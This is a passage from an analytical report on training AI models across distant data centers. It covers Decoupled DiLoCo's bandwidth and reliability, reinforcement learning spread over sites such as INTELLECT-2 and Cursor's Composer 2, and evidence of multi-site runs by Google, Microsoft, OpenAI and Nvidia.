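Goodput is the share of paid-for computing time spent on useful training work. Without the window, the syncer usually had results from only one learner, and the model was much worse. Adding the window raised scores to about the level of the fully synchronized run without making any learner wait.

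The syncer also has to decide how much each learner's contribution counts. It gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose learner A has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps since the last update. Learner B, which is half as fast, has processed 12 million in 12 steps. Learner C, which has lost half its chips, has processed 12 million in 24 steps. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. C counts for less than B because its steps used smaller batches, which give less precise gradients.

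Another problem is that averaging the learners' outer gradients shrinks the update, because the gradients are almost perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with 16 learners the update would be a quarter of the length. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the lengths and the directions separately, then multiplies them. With 16 learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

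A learner that has just joined, or has been offline for a long time, copies the current parameters and optimizer state from a healthy learner. The copy is about three times the size of the model, but the other learners keep training during the transfer.

### How much bandwidth it needs

Google simulated how much bandwidth, in gigabits per second (Gbps), a training run for a 5-billion-parameter model needs in order to spend 95 percent of its time computing.

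| Data centers | Computing time per step | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Decoupled DiLoCo needed about 60 times less bandwidth than data parallelism at 16 bits and more than 200 times less at 4 bits. The models were small by current standards. The amount of data exchanged grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training a trillion-parameter model across eight data centers with 5-second steps would need roughly 140 Gbps at 16 bits, compared with 8,000 Gbps for data parallelism.

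The team also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States, with eight learners: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to the company's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), the links carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which is achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center.

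According to Douillard, conventional data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. That is easy to believe, because the whole model is 192 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it once at those speeds would take 40 to 100 seconds, while a single fragment would take 2 to 4 seconds. But the technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team made no effort to obtain more than the minimum bandwidth. A company planning a large run would reserve better links in advance. The published results for this run cover only speed, so the evidence on model quality comes from other experiments.

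### Hardware failures

Google's main reason for developing Decoupled DiLoCo was reliability. The more chips a cluster has, the more often one of them fails. Google assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have a failure about every 13 seconds.

The team simulated the effect on goodput. The "elastic" baseline is data parallelism that can drop a group of broken chips, pause briefly to reorganize, and continue with the rest.

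| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, eight learners would finish the same work in half the time elastic data parallelism needs. A failure stops only the learner it happens in, so a system with M learners has about the same goodput as a single learner with 1/M as many chips. Douillard's announcement compares 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with 27 percent for data parallelism. Both figures are for 1.2 million chips without elasticity. Elastic data parallelism reaches 58 percent, so the choice of baseline greatly affects the comparison.

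These clusters were simulated. The physical experiments used thousands of chips, and when a simulated chip failed, the team shrank the real batch in proportion. Google also assumed a high failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate for Meta's cluster that works out to one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, a cluster of 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 700,000 chips do in Google's simulation, and the advantage would be closer to 93 percent against 65 percent. Another assumption favors the baseline, because Google allows only tens of seconds for reorganizing after a failure, while Meta's ordinary restarts took up to 10 minutes.

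The method has this advantage even on a single campus, so a company might adopt it there just to lose less time to failures. The software would then already be suitable for spreading a run over several sites.

Exchanging less data would also let sites join for only part of a run. Google simulated a daily cycle in which extra chips were available some of the time. The run started with four learners and added four more for half of the total computing, which cut its duration by 25 percent. With data parallelism, the same extra chips saved no time, because of the time spent copying the model to them and exchanging gradients over slower links. An operator could therefore train at a site that has spare electricity only at certain hours.

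### How much worse the model gets

In 2025, Charles and colleagues studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow and replicas are added. According to Epoch AI, their results imply that going from one replica to eight harms the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 contributors would need six times as much compute as a single data center, and the 23 sites in Epoch's 10 GW example would need about 1.8 times as much.

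That is far more than the 5 percent delay Epoch expects from synchronous training over six-petabit links. If the rule holds for large models, an operator who can afford the fiber should buy it. But the penalty may well be smaller for frontier models. Charles and colleagues found that it shrinks as models get larger, and the Google team reports the same trend for Decoupled DiLoCo.

Google compared average benchmark scores for ordinary data parallelism and for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners, without hardware failures.

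| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data parallelism at every scale. That seems fair for text, but on vision it was behind in three of the four comparisons, by up to two points. The benchmarks are also too coarse to establish whether the two methods perform equally well. The largest of the first three runs used about 24 times as much computing as the smallest and scored about 13 points higher on text and 18 on vision. At that rate, using 1.5 times less computing would lower the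 score by only about two points, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A mixture-of-experts model gave similarly close results (67.9 against 68.4 for text, and 55.1 against 54.9 for vision).

In tests on the 2-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of learners from 8 to 16 left the text score unchanged but lowered the vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce this loss.

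The most worrying result comes from Acker and colleagues, who studied what happens after pretraining. They used nanochat, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chatbot for about $100. They trained its 550-million-parameter model with eight workers, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with DiLoCo, then trained both versions further on conversations and example answers.

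After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, against 0.207 for the ordinary model. The gap was much wider after the later stages. The DiLoCo model got 24.7 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, so it did no better than guessing. The ordinary model got 33 percent. On a combined score for chat ability, the DiLoCo model got 0.016 and the ordinary model got 0.119. Acker and colleagues then repeated the later stages on the pretrained DiLoCo model using ordinary data parallelism, but it did just as badly. They concluded that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training couldn't repair.

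The Google team ran a similar test on its 5-billion-parameter models and found no such collapse. The models went through a shortened version of the later training that Google uses for Gemma 4.

| Pretraining method | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Multilingual (GMMLU) | Math (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
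| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The Google team thinks the results disagree because the DiLoCo model in the nanochat study was already worse after pretraining, and later stages don't close such a gap. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew so much. Other differences between the studies also favor Google's version. Its model was nine times larger, and it exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, whereas the nanochat workers trained alone for 100. Poor settings or a software error might also cause a drop to the level of guessing, and an experiment at a single model size can't rule them out.

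Google's figures are strong evidence against a general collapse, but weak evidence that later stages are entirely unharmed. The two Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about three points lower on knowledge. They scored higher on math, but differed from each other by almost seven points, so the math test is evidently noisy. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for a frontier-size model.

### The largest runs over weak links

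A typical home internet connection can upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years. Several companies have nevertheless trained useful models over the internet by using DiLoCo and strong compression.

One of the largest is Covenant 72B, which the company Covenant AI trained through Templar, its network of independent contributors. *ImportAI 449* (2026), a March issue of the Import AI newsletter, reports that the model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Around 20 contributors took part, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Covenant AI says the model is competitive with centrally trained models that used a similar or greater amount of computing. Import AI describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023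 or 2024.

Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so Covenant 72B needed roughly 5 × 10^23 calculations. A recent frontier run uses about 200 times as many, and Epoch AI estimates that models such as Grok 4 used about a thousand times as many as the largest internet runs. If each of Covenant 72B's 160 GPUs drew as much power as one in a standard Nvidia rack, the whole network drew around a quarter of a megawatt, spread over some 20 places.

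DiLoCo requires every contributor to have enough memory for a full copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing the model's layers among contributors. With this method, larger models also need less traffic relative to computing, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos used this approach to begin training a 100-billion-parameter model over the open internet. The model was split into 16 stages, which ran on single GPUs around the world at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center. This is the company's own figure from early in the run, so it is evidence about speed but not about the quality of a finished model.

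The computing power used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the largest internet training runs would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years. In its December 2025 study, Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030, mainly because of the number of chips required. At the time, Templar had about a three-hundredth of the training capacity of a frontier data center.

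Epoch used two earlier networks to estimate how far internet training might grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have done 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. Bitcoin runs on about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 calculations. A training network on that scale would need to pay participants, as Bitcoin does, and the largest AI companies have little reason to join one, since they can build more efficient data centers of their own.

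## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data across sites

Pretraining is hard to spread across distant sites because they have to keep their copies of the model's parameters synchronized. Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to spread out because most sites only run the model, while one updates its parameters. Cursor has already run RL this way on a trillion-parameter model, with clusters in the United States and Europe.

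### What the sites exchange

One step of RL goes as follows:

1. A cluster called the trainer sends its latest parameters, also called weights, to the other sites.
2. Those sites give the model tasks and let it work. Each complete attempt is a rollout. In a coding task, it might be a session of 50 turns in which the model reads files, runs programs and edits code.
3. A scorer grades each rollout, for example by running tests on the finished code.
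4. The sites send the rollouts and scores to the trainer, which updates the weights.

The trainer updates the model by comparing attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. If 4 out of 16 rollouts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. The trainer makes the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the others less likely. No rollout depends on any other, so the sites producing them don't need to contact each other.

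The text they send back is small. A batch of 4,096 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, is about 160 megabytes. The weights are much larger, but they are sent only once per step.

Generating synthetic data needs even less communication, because the model's weights don't change during generation. Each site receives the weights once and sends back text. A trillion tokens would take about five minutes to send over a 100 Gbps link.

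### Sending out the weights

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 terabits. In Cursor's run, a training step lasted 5 to 15 minutes, according to *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with engineers from Cursor and Fireworks AI, which ran the rollouts. A fast link can deliver the weights well within that time.

| Link | Full copy (8 terabits) | Compressed update (20.3 GiB) |
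|---|---|---|
| 1 Tbps | 8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 Gbps | 80 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 Gbps | 13 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 1 Gbps | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes |

The last column is possible because a training step leaves most weights unchanged in the rounded copy that the rollout sites use. The trainer keeps the weights at high precision and changes each one very slightly, usually by too little to alter the rounded value. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that more than 98 percent of 16-bit weights stay identical from one version to the next. Sending only the changes reduced an update from 1,024 GiB to an average of 20.3 GiB, or by about 98 percent. Total traffic over 50 steps fell by less, about 94 percent, because Fireworks also sends occasional full copies.

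Fireworks sells this service, but other researchers have found much the same. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that about 1 percent of weights change per step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a method that cuts communication about 100-fold and still gives the rollout sites an exact copy of the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a reduction of more than 100-fold in a live test over the public internet.

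### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, which had earlier trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, ran the first large public test. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of RL on a 32-billion-parameter model. A trusted cluster trained the model on rollouts from volunteers' machines around the world. Since anyone could join, the volunteers' software had to submit a kind of fingerprint of its calculations, which Prime Intellect checked for signs of cheating. A company that owned all the sites could skip this check.

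The weights came to 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone, at about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, collecting enough verified rollouts for a batch took another 29 minutes. The total of 43 minutes was about two of the trainer's 21-minute steps, so Prime Intellect trained on rollouts from a model two steps old, and the trainer's GPUs were rarely idle.

The finished model was only slightly better than the one Prime Intellect started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 math competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding benchmark, but it got slightly worse at following instructions. The starting model had already been through a lot of RL, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the logistics work than that the method produces strong models.

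### Composer 2

Cursor's run is closer to the frontier. Composer 2 is a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded compressed weight changes to ordinary cloud storage after every step, and each rollout cluster downloaded them, so the clusters needed no direct link to the trainer. Cursor says the changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", less than Fireworks' average of 20 gigabytes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks spoke of a 20-fold reduction, which would mean about 50 gigabytes. Even 50 gigabytes would cross a 10 Gbps link in 40 seconds.

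Cursor spread the work because it couldn't find a big enough cluster. Dzhulgakov said on the podcast that a cluster twice the size would have been much harder to get. When customer demand was low, Cursor also borrowed GPUs that normally served its customers, so some of the extra capacity came from sites that already had power. Some services supporting the run failed completely at times without stopping the trainer.

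On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from further pretraining on code, which Cursor did before the RL.

Using separate systems for rollouts and training caused a problem for Composer 2, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Small rounding differences between the two systems could make the trainer choose different experts from the ones that had produced the rollout, and so update parts of the model that had played no role in it. To prevent this, Cursor had the rollout system send the trainer a list of the experts used for each token. In a model with 60 expert layers and 8 active experts in each, that is 480 extra numbers per token, over 100 times as much data as the text. For a batch the size of INTELLECT-2's, it would add about 22 gigabytes, which is still manageable.

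### When rollouts are out of date

In the simplest form of RL, the trainer waits for the rollouts and the rollout machines wait for the new weights. Dzhulgakov estimates that this leaves half the capacity idle. Most large runs are asynchronous, so both sides keep working, and the trainer receives rollouts from a slightly older version of the model.

An outdated rollout can teach the wrong lesson, because it shows what an earlier version would have done. Many algorithms compensate by comparing how likely the two versions are to produce each token:

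r = probability under the current model / probability under the older model

A token that the current model is half as likely to produce then counts about half as much. Algorithms also limit the effect of r, so that a few unusual tokens can't cause a huge update. Prime Intellect found that the standard limit didn't cover tokens from below-average rollouts when those tokens had become much more likely, and training sometimes collapsed. Capping r at 4 in those cases made training much more stable.

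But Prime Intellect measured r from the start of each training step, so its correction ignored the two-step delay. This seems to have done little harm. In preliminary tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made the same progress with delays of up to four steps as it did with synchronous training. *ECHO-2* (2026) also matched centralized training with rollouts spread over long distances, on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence for very large models is only indirect, because Cursor has published no synchronous run to compare with Composer 2. Dzhulgakov guesses that asynchronous training loses "a few percent", which the busier GPUs more than make up for.

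Distance causes only a small part of the delay. Cursor's rollouts often ran for five to ten minutes or longer, while new weights usually reached the distant clusters in under a minute. A rollout could therefore be a step out of date even if the machines were beside the trainer. As developers train models on longer tasks, rollouts will take longer and distance will matter even less.

### How much of an RL run can leave the main site

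INTELLECT-2 used 4 to 4.5 times as much computing for rollouts as for training. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls it a "myth" that rollouts need more computing than training. He argues that producing a token takes one pass through the model, while learning from it takes the equivalent of three, so efficient rollouts should need only a third as many GPUs as training.

If a run used 1 GW in total and power were divided in proportion to computing, the trainer would need about 180 MW with INTELLECT-2's ratio and 750 MW with Cassano's.

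By Cassano's reasoning, INTELLECT-2 would have had to generate 13 or 14 tokens for every one it trained on. This is partly because Prime Intellect threw many rollouts away. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, the trainer has nothing to compare, so the volunteers kept generating until they had a full batch of useful rollouts. Cassano blames inefficient open-source software for the high ratios, and that may account for much of the rest. The ratio for frontier models probably lies between the two and rises as tasks get harder, because a model that rarely succeeds needs many attempts to produce one worth learning from.

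### How much computing goes to things other than pretraining

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, provides the best public estimates. It compares three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released.

| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
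|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs include RL, so pretraining for released models took an even smaller share. The remaining 77 to 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Separate experiments don't need to communicate, so a laboratory can run each one wherever it fits, although the largest still need a large site.

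These figures are rough. They measure spending, and experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models. The OpenAI estimate is also two years old.

More recent figures are less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't break that share down. If final runs took the same portion of it as at the other three companies, they would make up 6 to 15 percent of all Anthropic's computing. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor used 85 percent of the computing budget for Composer 2.5,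 the successor to Composer 2, on RL and other late-stage training. It's unclear whether the other 15 percent includes Moonshot's original pretraining.

Annual shares also understate how large a site a laboratory needs. If one final run takes 10 percent of a year's computing and lasts 100 days, it occupies about 37 percent of the laboratory's capacity while it runs. A run of the same length that takes 23 percent would occupy 84 percent. So a laboratory could use most of its computing for work that can be spread across distant sites and still want a very large site for a few months.

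Some developers also rely less on synthetic data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that Microsoft pretrained without any text written by language models. Pretraining used about 8,000 GPUs in one cluster, which would draw a little over 11 MW if each standard 72-GPU rack used 100 kW. Microsoft then used RL to train three specialist versions (one for science and math, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety) and combined them into one model. The report doesn't give the locations of these RL runs, but specialists wouldn't need to exchange anything until they were combined, so a company could train them at different sites.

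### What still needs a large or tightly linked site

The more of its computing a laboratory spends on rollouts, synthetic data and small experiments, the less a government can limit it by refusing it one huge site. A single rack can hold a trillion-parameter model, so a rollout site can be almost any size. RL still needs a pretrained model to start from. Cursor used Moonshot's, so it didn't need a site for the original pretraining. But a laboratory trying to build the best model in the world can't count on finding a good enough pretrained model to download.

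For now, the trainer also has to stay at one site. Cassano said of Cursor's run, "We can't do a global training cluster." Splitting the trainer would mean exchanging gradients, which don't compress the way weight updates do. But RL training steps are much longer than pretraining steps. For a trillion-parameter model, a 16-bit gradient would take 16 seconds to cross a 1 Tbps link, which would add about 5 percent to the time per update if the trainer made one every five minutes. An operator with good fiber could probably split an RL trainer between two sites, and DiLoCo might reduce the traffic.

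Epoch AI warns that a new training method could favor centralized sites again. Such a method might need the model's full list of probabilities for every token. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each list would be about 400 kilobytes, so a batch like INTELLECT-2's would take over 20 minutes to send at 100 Gbps. For Composer 2.5, Cursor already used a related technique in which the model learns from the probabilities it would have given after reading a hint. The trainer can recalculate such probabilities from the text, which avoids sending them but moves more of the work to the central site.

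A method that couldn't use outdated rollouts would be less of a problem for dispersed sites. The rollout machines would have to wait for new weights, but sending a compressed update over a 10 Gbps link takes 17 seconds, about 3 percent of a ten-minute step. The main loss would be the idle time caused by synchronous training, which would also occur on a single campus.

Cursor is now moving toward a more concentrated setup. It says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing and the Colossus 2 campus in Memphis.

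## What Google, Microsoft and others have run across sites

Since 2023, Google has trained its largest models in several data centers at once, and Microsoft has built a private fiber network for training runs that cross state lines. Neither company reveals much about individual runs. Most of the evidence comes from brief statements by developers or from outside analysts' inferences from satellite images and public records. The few published measurements come from companies that sell the equipment and tested it on small clusters.

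The term "data center" can mean one building or a whole campus, which adds to the confusion. A training run spread over five neighboring buildings still depends on one set of local approvals and usually on one utility. A run counts as multi-site only if it uses buildings on separate campuses with their own power connections.

### Google's Gemini models

Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models states that the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of them, on TPUs in multiple data centers. Google split the model among the chips within each "SuperPod" of 4,096 TPUs, used data parallelism between SuperPods, and kept the whole run synchronized. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but he wouldn't say how many.

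Kurian said splitting the run protected Google against a power failure at any one site and allowed a larger cluster than one place had the space and power to support. PaLM 2, the company's previous large model, had needed only one facility. Google also reported that goodput in its largest job rose from 85 to 97 percent. That gain came from recovering faster after failures, by copying the model from an intact replica instead of reloading it from storage, so it doesn't show how much the links between sites slowed the training.

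There is only weak evidence about how far apart the data centers were. In its report on Gemini 2.5, Google again mentions multiple data centers, but Epoch AI describes them as "multiple, nearby datacenter buildings". If that is right, they may have counted as a single site for permitting. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems these methods raise, also lists Gemini 1.5 as a model trained in several data centers and notes that the distances between them aren't public.

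The best account of where Google could run such training is *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It describes two regions where Google has several campuses close together. In the first, sites in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and in Omaha and Papillion, Nebraska, are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Patel and colleagues expected these four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The second region is around Columbus, Ohio, where they expected three campuses to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025. That date was probably too early, since *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a primer by the newsletter measuredai, gives the end of 2026 as Google's target for 1 GW of working AI capacity there.

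According to Patel and colleagues, Google also had software, called MegaScaler, that divided synchronous runs among several campuses within a region. The distances are short enough for this to work well. Fifty miles of fiber delays a signal by about 0.4 ms, and in a simulation by Li and colleagues, a delay of 1 ms made each training step only 7 percent longer. Even training Gemini across separate metropolitan areas need not have involved long distances, because Omaha and Lincoln count as separate areas. But Patel and colleagues are outsiders, and their account of what Google owned and planned doesn't connect a particular Gemini model with particular campuses.

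The details Google has released about newer models don't show whether it trained them at one site or several. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists TPUs as the hardware and notes that training can be distributed over multiple devices. Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, also trained on TPUs, using Google's Pathways software, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a summary on the blog thezvi. MegaScaler worked with Pathways in 2024, so Google could have split the run between campuses, but it could equally have used Pathways at one site.

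In 2026 Google introduced Virgo, a network for traffic between accelerators. Google Cloud describes it as one of three layers. The first connects accelerators within a pod, Virgo connects the pods, and an older network called Jupiter carries other traffic, such as data from storage. Google Cloud says that Virgo "can expand across multiple data centers", but *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Google intends to treat an entire campus as a single system. Virgo may therefore do more to enlarge individual sites than to connect distant ones.

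Google's clearest evidence on long-distance training is still the Decoupled DiLoCo experiment, in which it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The model was far smaller than frontier models, and the method was not ordinary synchronous training.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

In October 2025, Microsoft opened a data center near Atlanta, Georgia, the second in a series it calls Fairwater. The first is the Wisconsin campus that should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. The two sites are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a dedicated fiber network connects them directly, and the company plans to add more sites around the country.

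Microsoft says the availability of land and power has made it necessary to spread the work over distant sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that the computers needed to train new models would fill "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Microsoft is building one of the largest campuses in the world, so these statements are good evidence that the power available in one location already limits what the biggest developers plan.

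The network is large, although Microsoft doesn't give the capacity of the link between the two sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a more technical post, reports that the company added over 120,000 "fiber miles" across the United States in a year. Network operators normally count each strand in a cable separately, so 120,000 fiber miles would be enough for about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, between Wisconsin and Atlanta if Microsoft had put all of it on that route. Patel and colleagues give 20 to 60 terabits per second (Tbps) as typical for a pair, so 85 pairs could carry about 2 to 5 petabits per second (Pbps). The real link must share the new fiber with other routes, but it may also use older cables.

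That would fall a little short of the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, which involves a 72-trillion-parameter model, but it would be ample for today's models. The 16-bit gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take 8 ms to send at 2 Pbps, about as long as the signal takes to travel the distance.

Evidence that Microsoft has used the link to pretrain a model is much harder to find. The announcement names no model trained at both sites and gives no measurement of how efficiently they worked together. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, described such training as if it were already routine, saying of Fairwater that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". But in the same article, Russinovich said developers "need to make" training across regions possible, and added that nobody had really run into the problem yet.

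"One job" could also mean something easier than synchronous pretraining. Microsoft says that training now includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that its network lets customers assign these tasks to different sites. The Wisconsin site could pretrain one model while the Atlanta site generated rollouts for another, and Microsoft could fairly describe both as part of one system. The only large pretraining run that Microsoft has described in detail, for MAI-Thinking-1, used about 8,000 GPUs in a single cluster.

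Microsoft has built the sites and connected them, but it has not shown that a single pretraining run has spanned both sites. In December 2025, Epoch AI likewise wrote only that the linked gigawatt campuses of Microsoft, Google and others "could be used" to train models on an unprecedented scale.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, one of the customers Microsoft built the Fairwater network for, has also trained at least one model in more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports, citing the company, that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was trained this way. As with Gemini, the distances are unclear, and the data centers might have been next to each other or hundreds of miles apart.

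There seems to be no comparable statement about OpenAI's later models, so outsiders have had to infer its plans from construction and contracts. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft meant to connect several very large campuses and run training jobs across the country. Dylan Patel later said that the two companies' actions suggested they had worked out how to do it. He cited Microsoft's deals with fiber companies, worth more than $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Spending on that scale shows serious intent, but not which work the fiber carries, because the same cables can also serve customers or deliver weights to RL sites.

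Patel and colleagues were doubtful about synchronous training from coast to coast. A signal takes at least 43 ms to make the round trip, a delay they thought would be hard to overcome with standard methods. They expected companies to synchronize often within a campus, less often within a region and least often between regions. They expected links of about 5 Pbps between campuses in the same region and 1 Pbps between regions. Sending all the weights of a model with 100 trillion 32-bit parameters would then take 0.64 seconds within a region and 3.2 seconds between regions.

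### A measured run over 1,000 kilometers

Nvidia has published a comparison of training at one site and at two, which the AI developers have not. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Chicago. Then it repeated the training with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The divided cluster ran at more than 96 percent of the speed of the single one. Performance fell from 51 to 49 percent of the GPUs' theoretical maximum.

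Nvidia kept tensor, context and expert parallelism inside each data center. The GPUs at each site added up their gradients first, so the link between sites carried one total per site instead of a gradient from every copy of the model. Nvidia also split these totals into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still computing, which hid much of the delay.

Theoretical predictions of how much distance slows training differ widely. In a simulation by Papavasileiou and colleagues, separating two data centers by 1,000 km made training about 26 times slower. Nvidia measured a slowdown of about 4 percent on real hardware over the same distance, close to what Epoch AI calculated for its much larger example. Nvidia's result supports the view that distance slows training only slightly if the software keeps enough data in transit.

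Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 ms between the sites. Light in fiber would cover the 2,000 km round trip in 10 ms, so probably either the cable route was much longer than the straight-line distance or the network equipment added a substantial delay. An operator planning a network has to use the measured delay, not one calculated from the distance. The 21 ms delay slowed training very little, though it is about half the coast-to-coast round trip that Patel and colleagues considered so difficult.

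The test's main weakness is its small size. If each GPU drew as much power as one in a Fairwater rack, which Microsoft rates at about 140 kW for 72 GPUs, the whole cluster would have needed about 6 MW, or 3 MW per site. No operator would have to split a run of that size to find enough power. A frontier run uses far more GPUs, which process a batch faster and leave less time for each exchange. Nvidia doesn't give the link's capacity, so it is hard to estimate how much fiber a larger version would need. The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells the GPUs and wants customers to keep buying them when a site runs out of power.

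### WhiteFiber's two linked sites

WhiteFiber, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, claimed to have put the idea into commercial service in July 2026. It connected two groups of Nvidia H200 GPUs 52 miles (84 km) apart. According to DriveNets (2026), which supplied the network, the link carries 111.2 Tbps with a latency of 0.9 ms, and the GPUs work as a single "supercluster".

The latency is credible, since light takes about 0.8 ms to travel through 84 km of fiber and back. The capacity would also be useful. At 111.2 Tbps, the link could send the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 0.14 seconds. Training steps at Meta last about 20 seconds, so exchanging gradients once per step would add less than 1 percent to training time, even if computation stopped during the exchange. But for the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch's example, each exchange would take more than 10 seconds,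 over twice the time its GPUs spend on each batch.

DriveNets reports network performance but no results from a training run. The companies tested the network by comparing two racks of GPUs at the same site with two racks at different sites. Two racks put little strain on a 111 Tbps link, and traffic from thousands of GPUs sending at once is much harder to manage. The announcement doesn't give the two locations, the power available at either one, or the name of any model a customer has trained there. The claim that this is the industry's first commercial deployment may be true of rented clusters, but Google had split its own training between sites almost three years earlier.

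### Meta's Prometheus cluster

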